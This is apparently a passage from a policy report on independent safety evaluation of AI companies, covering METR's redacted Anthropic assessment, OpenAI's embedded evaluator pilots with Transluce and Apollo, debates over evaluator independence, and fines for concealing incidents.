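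METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, and it may be right on safety grounds. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

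OpenAI's program, announced on November 16, gives its four assessors narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks of losing control arise long before a model is released. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

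Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has the right to explain publicly the limits of its work. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of the agreement's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

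Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. She said employees matter because they tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had set up the program voluntarily, but he did not think it fulfilled the September promise.

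Others doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Anthropic's standard requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company, but friendship is harder to regulate. Anthropic gave up its veto a month after Gyges wrote, which answers part of the criticism, but it can still end the arrangement.

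The record so far gives some support to the idea that access to private material helps evaluators guard against deflation. METR used such material to find a miscounted survey answer and a public statement that sounded more certain than the private one. Access also has some value against inflation. METR judged the risk of catastrophe to be low in both reviews, when a group that profited from alarm might have said otherwise. But because METR judged the risk to be low both times, neither review tested what would happen if evaluators concluded that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to use. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Having a second team repeat a test protects against mistakes and bias in either direction.

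### Penalties for concealment

The state laws and the EU AI Act allow fines for hiding incidents or refusing information. These fines deter a company only if it expects to get caught. A $10 million fine with a one in ten chance of detection has an expected cost of $1 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of delaying a product. Evaluators inside the company and protected whistleblowers make fines more effective by raising the chance of detection.

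A penalty for concealment can also discourage testing, because a company that never ran a test has no result to hide. The penalty should come with a duty to test, and with leniency for companies that promptly report their own bad news. These laws are too new for anyone to know whether the threat of a fine makes AI companies more candid.

Inflation is harder to punish, because fining experts for false alarms would silence people who were right to worry about something unlikely. A trigger rule can still penalize dishonesty about checkable facts, such as hiding a payment, inventing a result or leaving out an experiment's failed runs. If a panel found that one of its members had done this, it could remove that member and recount the votes.
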